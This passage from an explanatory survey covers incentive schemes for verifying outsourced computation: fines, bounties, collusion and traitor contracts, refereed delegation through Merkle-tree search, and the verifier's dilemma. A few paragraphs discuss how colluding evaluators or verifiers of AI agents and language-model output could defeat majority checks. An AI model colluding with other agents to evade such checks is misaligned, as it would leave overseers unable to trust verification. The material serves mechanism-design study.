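Fining both agents whenever they disagree makes laziness an equilibrium again. At a reward of 10 and a fine of 40, an agent whose partner guesses breaks even by guessing too, but loses 10 per job by being honest, because it pays for the run and still gets fined one time in five. Khouzani and colleagues argue that agents who accept the contract would choose the honest equilibrium because it pays them at least as well as the lazy one. In the cheapest contract, though, both equilibria pay the same, so agents have little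 reason to choose the honest one.

*Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) applies occasional replication to database queries. It also considers a contract in which the client re-runs the query after a disagreement and punishes only the agent that cheated. In the running example, if the client does this and raises the reward to 11, each agent does strictly better by being honest than by guessing, whatever the other agent does. The client's cost rises to about 12.2 per job. The client must still be able to re-run a job when the two answers differ, but the fine of 40 covers the expense.

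### Agents who know which jobs are duplicated

Occasional replication depends on the two agents not knowing which jobs they have both received. If they can find out, they can run the program on those jobs and guess the answers to the rest. In the contract that costs 11.1, they would then guess on eight jobs out of nine without risk.

Khouzani and colleagues worked out the cheapest contract for agents who know whether another agent has the same job but do not coordinate their answers. When an agent knows it is the only one doing a job, only the possibility of an audit can keep it honest. The alternative is to give every job to two agents, so that no agent ever works alone. The table compares the costs in the running example for a client who can audit as often as it likes.

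| Fine cap | Jobs duplicated if agents cannot tell | Cost per job | Cheapest method if agents can tell | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | duplicate every job | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 15 | duplicate every job | 20 |
| 10 | 33% | 13.3 | duplicate every job | 20 |
| 40 | 11% | 11.1 | audit 20% | 18 |
| 90 | 5% | 10.5 | audit 10% | 14 |
| 390 | 1.3% | 10.1 | audit 2.5% | 11 |

With a fine cap of 40, the leak raises the client's cost per job from 11.1 to 18, so secrecy saves the client almost 7 per job. A client who can audit only one job in ten should combine the two methods by duplicating half of its jobs and auditing a fifth of the other half, at a cost of 19.

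### Agents who agree on a wrong answer

If the agents also agree on what to answer, duplicating every job no longer protects the client. The client can still re-run some jobs when the answers match, but Khouzani and colleagues prove that hiring a second agent is then a waste of money. Two agents who coordinate behave like a single agent, so the client could dismiss one, save a reward and audit the other just as often. In the running example, hiring two agents and auditing 20 percent of matching answers costs 28 per job, while hiring one agent and auditing at the same rate costs 18.

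A bounty can make replication worthwhile again by rewarding an agent for being right when the other is wrong. Suppose the client cannot collect fines, offers two agents 10 each for every job, and can afford to pay at most 100 for a single job. When the two answers differ, it re-runs the job one time in five and pays the full 100 to the agent who was right. If it doesn't re-run the job, it pays neither agent.

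Two agents who send the same wrong answer earn 10 each. If one of them runs the program and sends the right answer, it spends 10 and has a one in five chance of winning the bounty of 100, so it also earns 10 on average. A client who re-runs slightly more than a fifth of disagreements makes betrayal more profitable than colluding, which puts the agents in a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents are honest, the client spends 20 per job and pays no bounty.

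In general, a client with a budget of *R* per job has to be able to re-run a share 2*c*/*R* of disagreements. Fines weaken this version of the scheme, because the client would also have to fine the betrayer whenever it didn't re-run the job. Khouzani and colleagues therefore consider paying both agents the usual reward in those cases, which protects the betrayer but also pays the liar. With fines capped at 20, the client would have to re-run a third of disagreements.

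In the best of these schemes, the client pays the agents less when they disagree and it does not investigate. With fines capped at 20 and a budget of 100, the client pays each agent 4 in such cases and has to re-run the computation for only one disagreement in six. If the cap is above 30, the client does better to hire one agent and audit it.

All these schemes assume that the agents cannot make binding deals. Khouzani and colleagues acknowledge that, with such deals, the agents might plan for one of them to win the bounty and share it afterwards, or one might pass an honest result to the other.

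### Prisoner's, colluder's and traitor's contracts

Smart contracts make binding deals easy, even between agents who have no reason to trust each other. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, therefore designed one contract to keep two agents honest, a second to show how the agents could defeat it, and a third to prevent them from doing so. They wanted to use only two agents to keep the price down. According to Amazon's cost calculator, companies saved 50 to 69 percent by moving their computing to the cloud, so they could afford two copies of a job but usually not three.

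The client and both agents sign the prisoner's contract. Each agent pays a deposit *d* and must send its answer by a deadline. If the answers match, the client pays each agent a reward *w* and returns the deposits. If the answers differ or one is missing, the client calls in a trusted third party, who re-runs the program for a fee *h*. An agent that was wrong loses its deposit. If the other agent was right, it gets its reward, its own deposit and what remains of the lost deposit after the fee. In the earlier scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, the client itself had to pay for the re-run and the bounty, and the fine did not always cover these costs.

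The contract also protects the agents against a client who disappears. If the client has neither paid nor called in the third party by a final deadline, the smart contract pays every agent that sent an answer.

An agent that betrays its partner and sends the right answer earns *w* − *c* + *d* − *h*. If it sends the agreed wrong answer, it earns *w*. Betrayal therefore pays better if

*d* > *c* + *h*.

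If the third party charges 40 in the running example, the deposit must exceed 50, but the agents can deposit only 40. Now suppose the third party charges 25. With a deposit of 40 and a reward of 12, an agent earns 12 by keeping to the agreement and 17 by betraying its partner, who then loses 40. Both agents expect to be betrayed, so both run the program and each makes a profit of 2.

The agents can escape this outcome by signing a colluder's contract with each other. The ringleader proposes the contract and offers the other agent, the follower, a bribe *b*. Both agents pay a deposit *t* into the contract. If both send the agreed wrong answer to the client, they get their deposits back and the follower receives the bribe. If only one sends it, that agent takes everything in the contract.

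The ringleader gains from the agreement only if the bribe is smaller than the cost of the honest computation it avoids. Dong and colleagues set the deposit above *w* − *c* + 2*d* − *h* − *b*, which makes sending the agreed answer each agent's best choice whatever the other sends. With a bribe of 5, the deposit must exceed 52. If the agents deposit 60, the ringleader earns 7 and the follower 17, and an agent that sends the right answer while its partner keeps the agreement loses more than 40. A much smaller deposit might be enough, since anything above 5 makes betrayal unprofitable for an agent that expects its partner to keep the agreement.

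The client could respond by offering a larger reward for the right answer, but the agents could then raise their deposits, and so on without end. Dong and colleagues avoid this escalation with the traitor's contract, which lets an agent report the collusion and still fulfill its obligations under the colluder's contract.

The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the colluder's contract and paid into it. Before signing it too, the follower reports the plan to the client and signs the traitor's contract, depositing the third party's fee of 25. The client deposits *w* + 2*d* − *h*, or 67 in the example. The follower then signs the colluder's contract and sends the agreed wrong answer under the prisoner's contract. It has kept its promise to the ringleader, so it gets back its deposit of 60 and collects the bribe. It also runs the program and sends the right answer to the client under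 the traitor's contract.

The client now calls in the third party even though the two answers match. Both agents lose their deposits of 40 under the prisoner's contract, but the follower gets back its 25 and receives the client's 67. After paying 10 to run the program, the follower is left with 22, including the bribe, compared with the 17 it would have earned by staying loyal. The ringleader loses 45.

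| Contracts in force | What the agents do | Ringleader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's | Both run the program | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's | Both send the agreed wrong answer | 12 | 12 |
| Prisoner's | Follower betrays the ringleader | −40 | 17 |
| Prisoner's and colluder's | Both send the agreed wrong answer | 7 | 17 |
| Prisoner's and colluder's | Follower sends the right answer | 20 | −43 |
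| All three | Follower reports the plan | −45 | 22 |

An agent earns more by reporting the collusion than by staying loyal if *d* > *c* + *h*, the same condition that made betrayal profitable under the prisoner's contract. A ringleader who expects this never proposes the colluder's contract, so both agents run the program. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which every choice must be the player's best when they make it. The client signs a traitor's contract only with the first agent that reports, and an agent that falsely reports collusion loses its 25.

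The contracts cost little to run because the agents do the computing outside the blockchain. Dong and colleagues ran all three on the public Ethereum network in 2017, when ether, the network's currency, cost about $87 per unit. The prisoner's contract cost $0.65 in transaction fees without a dispute and $0.88 with one. The colluder's contract cost $0.42 and the traitor's contract $0.53. These costs rise and fall with the price of ether and the network's fees.

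Dong and colleagues argue that the agents cannot counter the traitor's contract, because what they receive after the third party's ruling no longer depends on what their partner did. This seems too optimistic. Matching answers normally lead to no dispute, so if the client still calls in the third party, one of the agents has probably reported the collusion. A colluder's contract could then destroy both deposits, and a follower who reported would lose 43 rather than gain 22. The model excludes such contracts by assuming that money moves only among the parties.

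The model also covers only a single job. Wang, Ren and Song, in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification*, object that agents who meet repeatedly come to trust each other and have more to gain from collusion, so deposits no longer deter them. The numbers above support this objection. The follower gains 5 by reporting the ringleader but loses 15 on every later job on which the two would have colluded on the same terms, so just one such job makes staying loyal the better choice.

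Wang and colleagues propose reputation certificates as a remedy. Belenkiy and colleagues have the client draw new partners at random for every job, so agents in a large pool have little chance to build trust.

### Copying an answer from the blockchain

A client may want a smart contract to compare the answers too, so that neither side has to trust the other to pay. But everyone can read what agents send to a smart contract. In *Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation*, Küpçü and Safavi-Naini (2021) showed that this visibility defeats every earlier replication scheme with a proof of correctness. One agent waits until the other has submitted its answer, then copies it and submits it as its own. The answers match, so the smart contract pays both agents.

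If one agent runs the program and the other copies its answer, the client gets the right answer but pays twice for one run. With a reward of 12 and a computing cost of 10, the copier makes 12 and the honest agent makes 2, so each would rather wait for the other. Worse, an agent that expects its partner to copy has no reason to run the program either. It can submit a guess, which its partner will copy, and both make 12 even if the guess is wrong. A bounty doesn't help, because the answers never differ.

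In the implementation by Dong and colleagues, the agents post only commitments on the blockchain and send their answers to the client privately. This hides the answers from an agent that would copy them, but the client has to receive and compare the answers itself.

Küpçü and Safavi-Naini's repair keeps the comparison in the smart contract and adds two inexpensive challenge-response protocols, in which an agent must answer questions about the result it submitted. The questions can expose an agent that copied a hash, because it does not know the trace behind it. With suitable rewards, fines and bounties, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to compute the answer correctly. In ChainCatcher's interview *Incentivized Outsourcing of Smart Contracts and Verifiable Computing Systems* (2023), Safavi-Naini cautioned that the analysis uses estimates of blockchain parameters that may be hard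 to obtain in practice. At the time, nobody had extended the result to more than two agents.

In *Delegate*, Biçer and Küpçü (2026) have since designed a protocol for many agents and proved it secure against coalitions. Their protocol also prevents copying, which earlier repairs only made unprofitable. Agents first submit commitments to their answers and reveal the answers later, so no agent can see another's answer in time to copy it. An ordinary commitment might not be enough, because an agent could copy another's commitment and later copy the information that opens it. They prove their submission protocol secure even when it runs alongside other protocols.

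### When one owner controls both agents

A commitment stops an agent from copying a stranger's answer, but it cannot stop two agents with the same owner from sharing an answer privately. Bounties and traitor's contracts don't help, because the owner cares only about the agents' combined earnings. In the example with all three contracts, reporting the plan earns the follower 22 but costs the ringleader 45, so an owner of both would lose 23 by reporting but earn 24 by sending the same wrong answer twice. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each agent acts in its own interest.

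The client can still deter an owner of both agents from guessing by re-running some of the matching answers. An honest owner runs the program once and submits the result twice, so guessing saves only 10, while a failed audit costs the owner two rewards and two fines. With rewards of 10 and fines of 40, re-running one matching answer in ten is enough. The client then spends 24 per job, which is still more than the 18 needed to hire and audit one agent.

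A bounty can backfire if one owner controls both agents. The owner can have one agent send the right answer and the other a wrong one, then collect the bounty. If the client investigates every disagreement, this earns the owner more than sending the right answer twice whenever the bounty is larger than the reward plus the fine. A client who charges no fines and offers a bounty of 100 would lose money to such an owner on every job.

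Drawing agents at random from a large pool makes it less likely that one owner gets both copies of a job. Belenkiy and colleagues show that colluders who make up a share *g* of the pool get all *m* copies with probability *gᵐ*. Someone who owns a tenth of the agents therefore gets both copies of about 1 percent of jobs. Hiring a third agent for each job lowers the chance that this owner gets every copy to 0.1 percent, but raises the client's cost from 20 to 30.

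Colluders who want to waste the client's time need to control only one agent on a job, because a single wrong answer forces a re-run. If the fine is four times the reward, each job has two agents, and colluders make up 5 percent of the pool, they can force re-runs on at most 2 percent of jobs before they run out of money. If each re-run costs 40, this adds at most 0.8 to the average cost of a job, not counting any fines the client collects.

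These calculations require the client to know roughly what share of the pool one owner can control. On an open network, an owner can register under many names (a Sybil attack). Requiring a deposit for each name makes the attack more expensive but does not stop someone with enough money. The mechanism in *It Takes Two* (2024), which rewards people who verify blockchain transactions, offers some protection against collusion, but only if the colluders cannot create fake identities.

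The client can also cheat by secretly controlling one of the agents. If the contract fines both agents whenever they disagree, the client can have its own agent send a wrong answer and then collect the other's deposit. To guard against this, *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) has the client and the agent jointly draw a second party at random to verify the answer. The agent signs the draw, so a client who picks its own verifier has no signature to show in a dispute. Neither side can choose an accomplice as verifier, but the draw may still select one by chance.

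If agents decide by majority vote, adding more of them helps only until the colluders have a majority. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for AI agents that trade with one another, has three evaluators check each piece of work. If each has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fault, the system detects 87.5 percent of faults when none of them collude, 75 percent when one does, and none when two do. Evaluators with different owners may also make the same mistakes if they use the same language model.

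*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system for checking the output of language models run by strangers. Any honest verifier can overrule the majority by sending the smart contract a cryptographic proof that an answer is wrong. The proof takes a lot of computation to produce, but it is needed only when there is a dispute. This defeats any coalition that leaves out at least one verifier, but not an owner who controls them all.

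*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (November 2026) describes a network in which strangers run AI models for one another. Its security analysis assumes that auditors do not collude with the workers they check, and it still lists collusion as an open problem. The paper suggests having several independent auditors check each other's work, but the network would first need a way to tell whether auditors with different names are independent.

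## The Minimal Refereed Mechanism, which settles disagreements with little work

To find out which of two disagreeing agents is wrong, the client usually has to rerun the program or pay someone else to rerun it. But since both agents start from the same input, their runs must differ at some step. If the client can find the first such step, it only has to carry out that step to see who made the mistake.

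The idea comes from complexity theory. In 1997 Feige and Kilian analyzed games between two powerful provers, one arguing that a statement is true and the other that it is false. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) recounts their proof that a client with modest computing power can use such a game to settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time. With a single prover, the client can settle only questions that need a moderate amount of memory, which is probably a smaller class. But Kong and colleagues point out that Feige and Kilian's game puts a heavy burden on the honest prover.

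Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, used hash functions to make the method practical. Their client gives the program to several agents and is sure to get the right answer if at least one of them is honest. The number of messages grows only with the logarithm of the running time. They built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Their longer paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach its name. It also contains a protocol that takes a single round of messages and does not depend on hash functions, but works only for programs that split up well into parallel parts. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one of the 2013 protocols is now used commercially to give competing agents a reason to be truthful.

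### Finding the first disagreement

Suppose a program starts with the number 1 and doubles it seven times, which gives a trace of eight steps, counting the input as the first. Alice runs it correctly, but Bob makes a mistake at step 6 and continues from the wrong result.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 33 | 66 | 132 |

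Each agent commits to its trace with a Merkle tree. In this example, the tree has eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then one, called the root. Alice and Bob each send the client an answer and a root. Their answers differ and so do their roots, so the client starts to search.

The client asks each agent for the two hashes directly below the root and checks that they combine to give the root. Alice and Bob give the same left-hand hash, which covers steps 1 to 4, but different right-hand hashes. The client therefore asks for the hashes of steps 5–6 and steps 7–8. Both differ between the agents, so the client follows the earlier one to find the first disagreement. It asks for the hashes of steps 5 and 6 and finds that the agents agree on step 5 but not on step 6. The client then asks for the actual numbers. Both agents give 16 for step 5, which the client doubles to get 32, and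 Bob loses because he gave a different number for step 6.

Bob cannot defend himself by claiming that he had a different number at step 5, because that number would have to give the hash he has already sent. Changing his account at any point would require two different inputs with the same hash.

Six of the seven doublings in Bob's trace are correct, since 66 is twice 33 and so on. A client who checked one doubling at random, as in the scheme of Monrose and colleagues, would catch him only one time in seven. The search finds the mistake every time because the client can locate it by comparing Bob's trace with Alice's. Doubling the length of the trace adds one question to the search, so a trace of a million steps takes 20 questions and one of a billion takes 30.

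A real program has more than one number in memory, so Kong and colleagues picture its trace as a table with *T* rows, one for each step, and *S* columns, one for each memory cell. Each agent divides every row into small blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. The roots of these row trees are the leaves of a larger tree over all *T* rows. The client searches down the large tree to a row and then down that row's tree to a block. It asks for the matching block in the row above, carries out the step and compares the result with what each agent claimed. The agents' hashes for the row above agree, so if they give different contents for the block there, at least one of them cannot connect its block to that row's root. If the search ends in the first row, the client compares the block with the program's input.

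With a billion steps and a million blocks of memory, the search passes through 50 levels. At each level, each agent sends two 32-byte hashes, about 6,400 bytes in total over the whole search. In general, the client's time and memory need to grow only in proportion to log *S* + log *T*, so a phone could do this easily.

### More than two agents

On a blockchain, the client is often a smart contract, and anyone may submit an answer. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, Nehab and Teixeira (2022) consider one honest agent facing hundreds of dishonest ones, perhaps all with the same owner. In the method of Canetti and colleagues, as they describe it, agents commit only to the program's final state and compute earlier states when the client asks for them. This works well with two agents, but with many, the honest agent may face a series of disputes, up to one for each dishonest agent.

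A knockout tournament would take far fewer rounds, but it can fail when two agents submit the same right answer, because one may be a saboteur who defends it badly on purpose and gets the honest agent eliminated. Nehab and Teixeira avoid this by making every agent commit to its whole trace. Agents with the same root form a team, and any member can answer for it, because the root permits only one answer to each question. The number of matches the honest agent must win then grows with the logarithm of the number of opponents.

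In Nehab and Teixeira's largest test, one honest agent defeated 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a program of about 10 billion instructions. The tournament had nine rounds and took 128 minutes on a single machine with 48 cores. They estimate it would have taken about 72 minutes if each agent had had its own core.

The tournament still depends on at least one agent being honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde* that if all the agents are dishonest, the client exposes all but one and accepts the remaining agent's wrong answer.

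### Payments that make both agents honest

Kong and colleagues do not assume that anyone is honest. Their Minimal Refereed Mechanism combines the search with a large payment, much like the bounty of Belenkiy and colleagues, to an agent who tells the truth when its partner does not.

The client draws a new key for the hash function and sends it to Alice and Bob with the program. The key changes every hash, so an agent cannot reuse a root saved from an earlier run of the same job. Each agent runs the program, builds the tree and sends the client the output, the running time *t* and the root. They send these privately, which prevents the copying that Küpçü and Safavi-Naini warned about.

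If the two submissions match, the client pays each agent

*d*₁(*t*) = *M*(*t*) + *b*,

where *M*(*t*) is the cost of running and hashing *t* steps, which the client has to know, and *b* is a small profit. If they differ, the client searches for the first disagreement and declares each agent a winner or a loser. A loser gets nothing, and a winner gets

*d*₂ = 2(*M*(*T*) + *A*) + 2*b*.

Here *T* is the longest running time the client allows, and *A* is the most an honest agent may have to spend on answering the client's questions.

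Sometimes the roots match but the outputs or the running times differ. A correct trace reaches its halting state only in its last row. If Alice reports eight steps and Bob reports six, the client asks for the sixth row, and Bob loses if it doesn't contain the halting state.

Suppose that a full run with its hashes takes 1,000,000 steps, that answering questions takes at most 100, and that the client sets *b* at 2,000, with payments also counted in steps. Each agent then gets 1,002,000 if they agree, and a lone winner gets 2,004,200. If a million steps cost 10 in the money of the running example, the client pays each agent 10.02 when they agree, or 20.04 per job. A dispute with one winner costs the client almost the same, because the winner receives roughly the wages of both agents.

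The mechanism uses no fines, deposits or re-runs. A client who audits a single agent and cannot collect fines pays 40 per job, about twice what the mechanism costs. But once the fine cap exceeds 30, auditing one agent costs less than 20 and is cheaper than the mechanism, provided the client can re-run the program.

Honest agents also face less risk than under the contracts that fine both agents whenever they disagree. An honest agent earns 2,000 if its partner agrees with it and at least 1,004,100 if its partner submits something else, whether through dishonesty or a broken machine.

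### Why every equilibrium is honest

The proof uses two properties of the search. An agent who runs the program correctly and answers every question correctly wins any dispute, because the client declares an agent the loser only after catching an error. When either agent is dishonest, both can win only if somebody has found two inputs with the same hash. Kong and colleagues allow a probability of at most 1 in 1,024 for this, which they call *δ*.

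The table shows what the agents earn in the example after subtracting their costs. A dishonest agent spends nothing and submits an invented result.

| What they submit | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit the right result | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both submit the same wrong result | 1,002,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Alice submits the right result, Bob a wrong one | 1,004,100 | 0 |

If Bob is honest, Alice can earn 2,000 by being honest too. If she invents a result, she loses the dispute unless she is lucky enough to hit on a hash collision. Her chance of winning 2,004,200 is then at most 1 in 1,024, which is worth about 1,957 on average, so she prefers to be honest. This comparison determines how large *b* has to be. If the chance of guessing the right root is negligible, the condition is

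*b* > 2*δ*(*M*(*T*) + *A*)/(1 − 2*δ*),

which comes to about 1,957, or roughly 0.2 percent of the honest cost.

Even this small profit is larger than it needs to be, because it allows for agents who put enormous effort into finding collisions. No sensible agent would spend more on the search than the prize of 2,004,200. Two agents who together take fewer than 2²² steps find a collision in a 256-bit hash with probability at most 1/2²¹². For such agents *b* could be practically zero, and Kong and colleagues note that it gets smaller as *δ* and the chance of guessing get smaller.

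Guessing has a much larger effect on the formula. If a lazy agent can guess the right root with probability *ε*, the client has to add *εM*(*T*)/(1 − *ε*) to the numerator. At *ε* = 1/2, the required profit rises to just over a million, which doubles the price of the job. But here too the proof is very conservative, because it treats an agent who guesses right as if it had done no work. An agent who skips only one step of the program and guesses a single bit saves about one step of work and has an even chance of losing a payment of about a million, so it has no reason to guess even if *b* is tiny.

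*ε* stays small only if the agents have no shortcut for obtaining the root. Collision resistance does not guarantee this, so Kong and colleagues assume that the hash function behaves like a random function, as Belenkiy and colleagues did for their trace hash.

Suppose Alice and Bob both plan to submit the same wrong result. Each would earn 1,002,000, five hundred times the honest profit. But if Alice instead runs the program and submits the right result, she wins the dispute and earns 2,004,200 − 1,000,100 = 1,004,100. Either of them can therefore gain 2,100 by betraying the other, so the plan is not an equilibrium. Reporting an inflated running time doesn't help them, because the calculation already uses the payment for the longest run the client allows.

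Alice and Bob could also submit different wrong results. The client then looks only at the first disagreement, so one of the liars may win. Kong and colleagues assume nothing about which one. Suppose Alice does no work and wins a share *p* of these disputes. She earns 2,004,200 × *p* on average, but would have earned at least 1,004,100 by being honest. Lying is therefore worthwhile for her only if she wins at least 50.1 percent of them. The same is true of Bob, and they cannot both win more than half, so lying cannot be worthwhile for both.

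The prize has to be slightly more than twice the cost of computing honestly. With a prize of 1,500,000, two liars who each won half of their disputes would earn 750,000 on average, while an honest agent would earn about 500,000 from a dispute after paying for the computation. Both agents would rather lie, and the client would get a wrong answer every time.

The full proof also covers agents who choose at random between honesty and several kinds of lie. Kong and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether the submissions match, whether they are right and who wins the dispute. For each agent, they express as an inequality the condition that it cannot gain by switching to honesty. Unless neither agent ever wins by lying, Alice's inequality holds only if she wins that way more often than Bob, and Bob's holds only if he does so more often than Alice. Both can therefore hold only if neither ever wins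 by lying. The inequalities then imply that every other dishonest outcome also has probability zero, so both agents submit the right result in every equilibrium.

### An agent who offers to share its result

The mechanism does not require the client to keep Alice and Bob from talking to each other. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she has run the program and offers him her output, running time and root for free. If she is telling the truth, Bob can submit her result as his own and earn 1,002,000 without doing any work.

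Bob should not believe her, though. If Alice gives him a false result and submits the right one herself, she earns 1,004,100 instead of 2,000, and Bob gets nothing. He could ask to see parts of her trace, but one false step among a million is enough to make the result wrong, and a few random checks would almost certainly miss it. He can be sure of her result only by running the program himself, which would make her result unnecessary.

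Bob can't profitably pay Alice for a truthful result. He would have to offer more than the 1,002,100 she would gain by deceiving him, and the right result saves him only a million. A promise to return the favor on the next job wouldn't persuade her either if nothing holds him to it. As long as neither agent can make a binding promise, both have to decide what to submit as if they had never spoken.

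### Agents who can make binding deals

The proof does not cover agents who can sign contracts with each other, and the mechanism is very vulnerable to them. An agent gains only 2,100 more by betraying its partner than by submitting the same wrong result, so two agents can safely cheat the client if each puts slightly more than that into a smart contract that makes a traitor forfeit the deposit. In the running example's currency, a deposit of 0.03 would be enough, compared with the 60 deposited by the colluders in Dong and colleagues' work.

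Agents who expect to meet again may not need a contract to collude. Each earns a million more from a job when they cheat together than when they work honestly. Staying loyal is therefore better than taking the 2,100 for betrayal if betrayal would forfeit even a 1 percent chance of another such job.

The client could make betrayal more tempting by raising the prize, which costs nothing as long as the agents are honest. Doubling the prize to 4,008,400 would let a traitor gain about two million. But, as with other large bounties, someone who owns both agents could stage a dispute and collect 4,008,400, twice what the agents would get for agreeing. At the prize set by Kong and colleagues, staging a dispute brings the owner only 200 more than agreement, and answering the client's questions uses up most or all of that.

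Even the original prize gives agents with a common owner a reason to stage a dispute if the program stops well before the client's time limit. Suppose a full-length run would cost 1,000,000 but this one costs 500,000. Two matching results then earn 1,004,000 in total, while the prize is still 2,004,200 because it depends on the limit. A client worried about common ownership should therefore set the limit as close to the real running time as it can.

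More agents would make a conspiracy harder to organize, but the proof covers only two. Nehab and Teixeira's tournament shows that the search works with any number of agents, though they leave open how to pay them. Biçer and Küpçü wrote in 2026 that earlier payment schemes either handled only two agents or lacked a proof against coalitions whose members all cooperate fully.

### Where honesty is not the best reply

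Honesty is the best choice for an agent whose partner is honest, but not against every partner. Suppose Alice knows that Bob will stop after 1,000 steps and submit whatever he has. She only has to run 1,001 steps, write a halting state into the next row and submit that. Their traces first disagree at a step where hers is right and his is wrong, so she wins the full prize with a thousandth of the work, and the client accepts her wrong answer.

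This cannot happen when the client re-runs the whole program after a disagreement, because that exposes both liars. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism, unlike the scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, does not make honesty dominant. The search needs so little work because it ignores everything after the first disagreement. In equilibrium this does no harm, because Bob would do better to run the program. But if a fault makes Bob's software stop early and Alice knows about it, the client can end up with a wrong answer even though only Alice meant to cheat.

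Honesty also fails a stricter test called subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be best at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. In the doubling example, suppose both agents have claimed that step 5 is 17 and the client now asks them about step 6. The client will double 17 and expect 34, so an agent who gives the true value, 32, loses to one who answers 34.

Kong and colleagues consider this harmless. Two honest agents never agree on a false step, so the situation never comes up between them, and neither relies on a threat it would not carry out. Their definition of honesty therefore covers only the result an agent submits after running the program, which is what the client wants to know. An agent who submits the right result but would have given nonsense answers in a dispute still counts as honest, as long as no dispute happens.

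### What the hashes cost

Each step of the program changes only a few memory cells, so an agent can update the roughly log *S* hashes on the path from the changed block to the root instead of rebuilding the whole tree for the next row. The total work grows as *S* + *T* log *S*. With a million blocks of memory, that means about 20 hashes per step, and on an ordinary computer a hash takes far longer than a simple instruction. Kong and colleagues recommend the mechanism especially for programs that need little memory.

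The agent also has to keep the tree in case of a dispute. The row roots alone take up 32 gigabytes for a billion steps, at 32 bytes per hash. An agent who throws the tree away can rebuild it by running the program again, but then *A* is about as large as the honest cost, and the client has to offer roughly twice the prize.

Nehab and Teixeira reduce both costs by having agents hash the program's state only at long intervals, once every 16.8 million steps in their large test. If two agents disagree, they hash the disputed stretch at shorter intervals, and after four such stages the client has found the single disputed step. On one core, the hashing still raised the running time of their test program from 109 to 250 seconds. If the honest cost in the running example rose in the same proportion, from 10 to about 23, two agents would cost the client 46, more than the 40 it would spend on running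 the program itself. Agents could hash less often, but disputes would then take more work. However, Kong and colleagues' proof assumes that agents commit to every step at the start, so hashing at intervals would need its own proof.

The overhead is much lower for neural networks, where each training step involves a huge amount of arithmetic. Arun and colleagues have agents save and hash a model's state at a limited number of checkpoints during training. Hashing one checkpoint took around 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. If two agents disagree, they re-run the training between two checkpoints, saving more often, until the client finds the first step where their results differ. They repeat less than 6 percent of the training with 20 checkpoints at each stage and about 1 percent with 100, but saving the larger model's parameters at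 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes.

A single training step may still be too much work for the client, so a second search finds the first operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication, on which the agents disagree. Carrying out that operation takes the client about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The mechanism requires honest agents to get exactly the same numbers, but different graphics cards often don't produce the same numbers without special software.

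Arun and colleagues put the total overhead at less than a factor of ten, and at least a factor of two because two agents do the same job. That is well below the factor of about 50 for Solberg's cryptographic proofs.

### Running most jobs only once

Kong and colleagues suggest that a client with many jobs give the vast majority of them to a single agent, which would cut the cost almost in half. Like the occasional replication proposed by Pham and colleagues, this saves money only if the client can collect fines.

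With a fine of 40 for the loser of a dispute, the client can again duplicate one job in nine and spend about 11.1 per job before hashing, but it must offer a larger prize. Each agent shares only one in five of its jobs with a partner. If two agents always submit the same wrong answers, one who betrays the other therefore gives up the wages from guessing on five jobs to win one prize. Betrayal is better only if the prize is above 60, compared with about 20 when the client duplicates every job. The client must be able to pay this prize, although it never has to while the agents are honest.

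## Paying people to check

A client who cannot re-run a job can hire a checker, a third party who tests the agent's answer. This may also cost less than an audit by the client, since a checker with hardware like the agent's can repeat the run for 10 instead of 40. But the client can't observe the checker's work any better than the agent's. A checker paid a flat wage for every answer it approves can approve them all without testing any.

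The client could instead pay the checker only for exposing a wrong answer, out of the agent's deposit. The checker then earns money only when agents cheat, so if checking deters cheating, the checker has no paid reason to continue. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, makes this point with the example of police who are paid per crime solved.

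### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this problem the verifier's dilemma when they studied Ethereum. At the time, Ethereum's miners raced to add the next block of transactions to the blockchain, and the winner earned new coins. Miners were also supposed to check the transactions in each other's blocks, but nobody paid them for that. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that a miner who spends a long time checking falls behind in the race. A miner who skips the check may end up building on a block that the others reject, so the better choice depends on what the others do. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) attributes a split in the Bitcoin blockchain on July 4, 2015 to the dilemma.

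Optimistic rollups have the same problem. These systems process transactions outside a blockchain to save fees, and someone regularly posts a claim about the result, backed by a deposit. Others usually have a week to dispute the claim, and a dispute starts a search for the first wrong step. If nobody disputes the claim, the blockchain accepts it even if it is wrong. One honest checker is enough to keep a rollup safe, but Landis (2023) argues in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that the incentives do not support the behavior rollups rely on.

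### How often agents cheat

Suppose an agent earns *r* for an answer that nobody disputes, honest execution costs *c*, and a guess is never right. A checker can pay *k* to test the answer and receives the agent's deposit *D* if the answer is wrong. If the agent were always honest, the checker would stop checking, and the agent would then do better to guess. If the agent always guessed, the checker would always check, and the agent would do better to be honest. So in equilibrium both randomize.

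Let *x* be the probability that the agent cheats and *y* the probability that the checker checks. The checker is willing to choose at random only if checking earns it the same as doing nothing:

*xD* − *k* = 0, so *x* = *k*/*D*.

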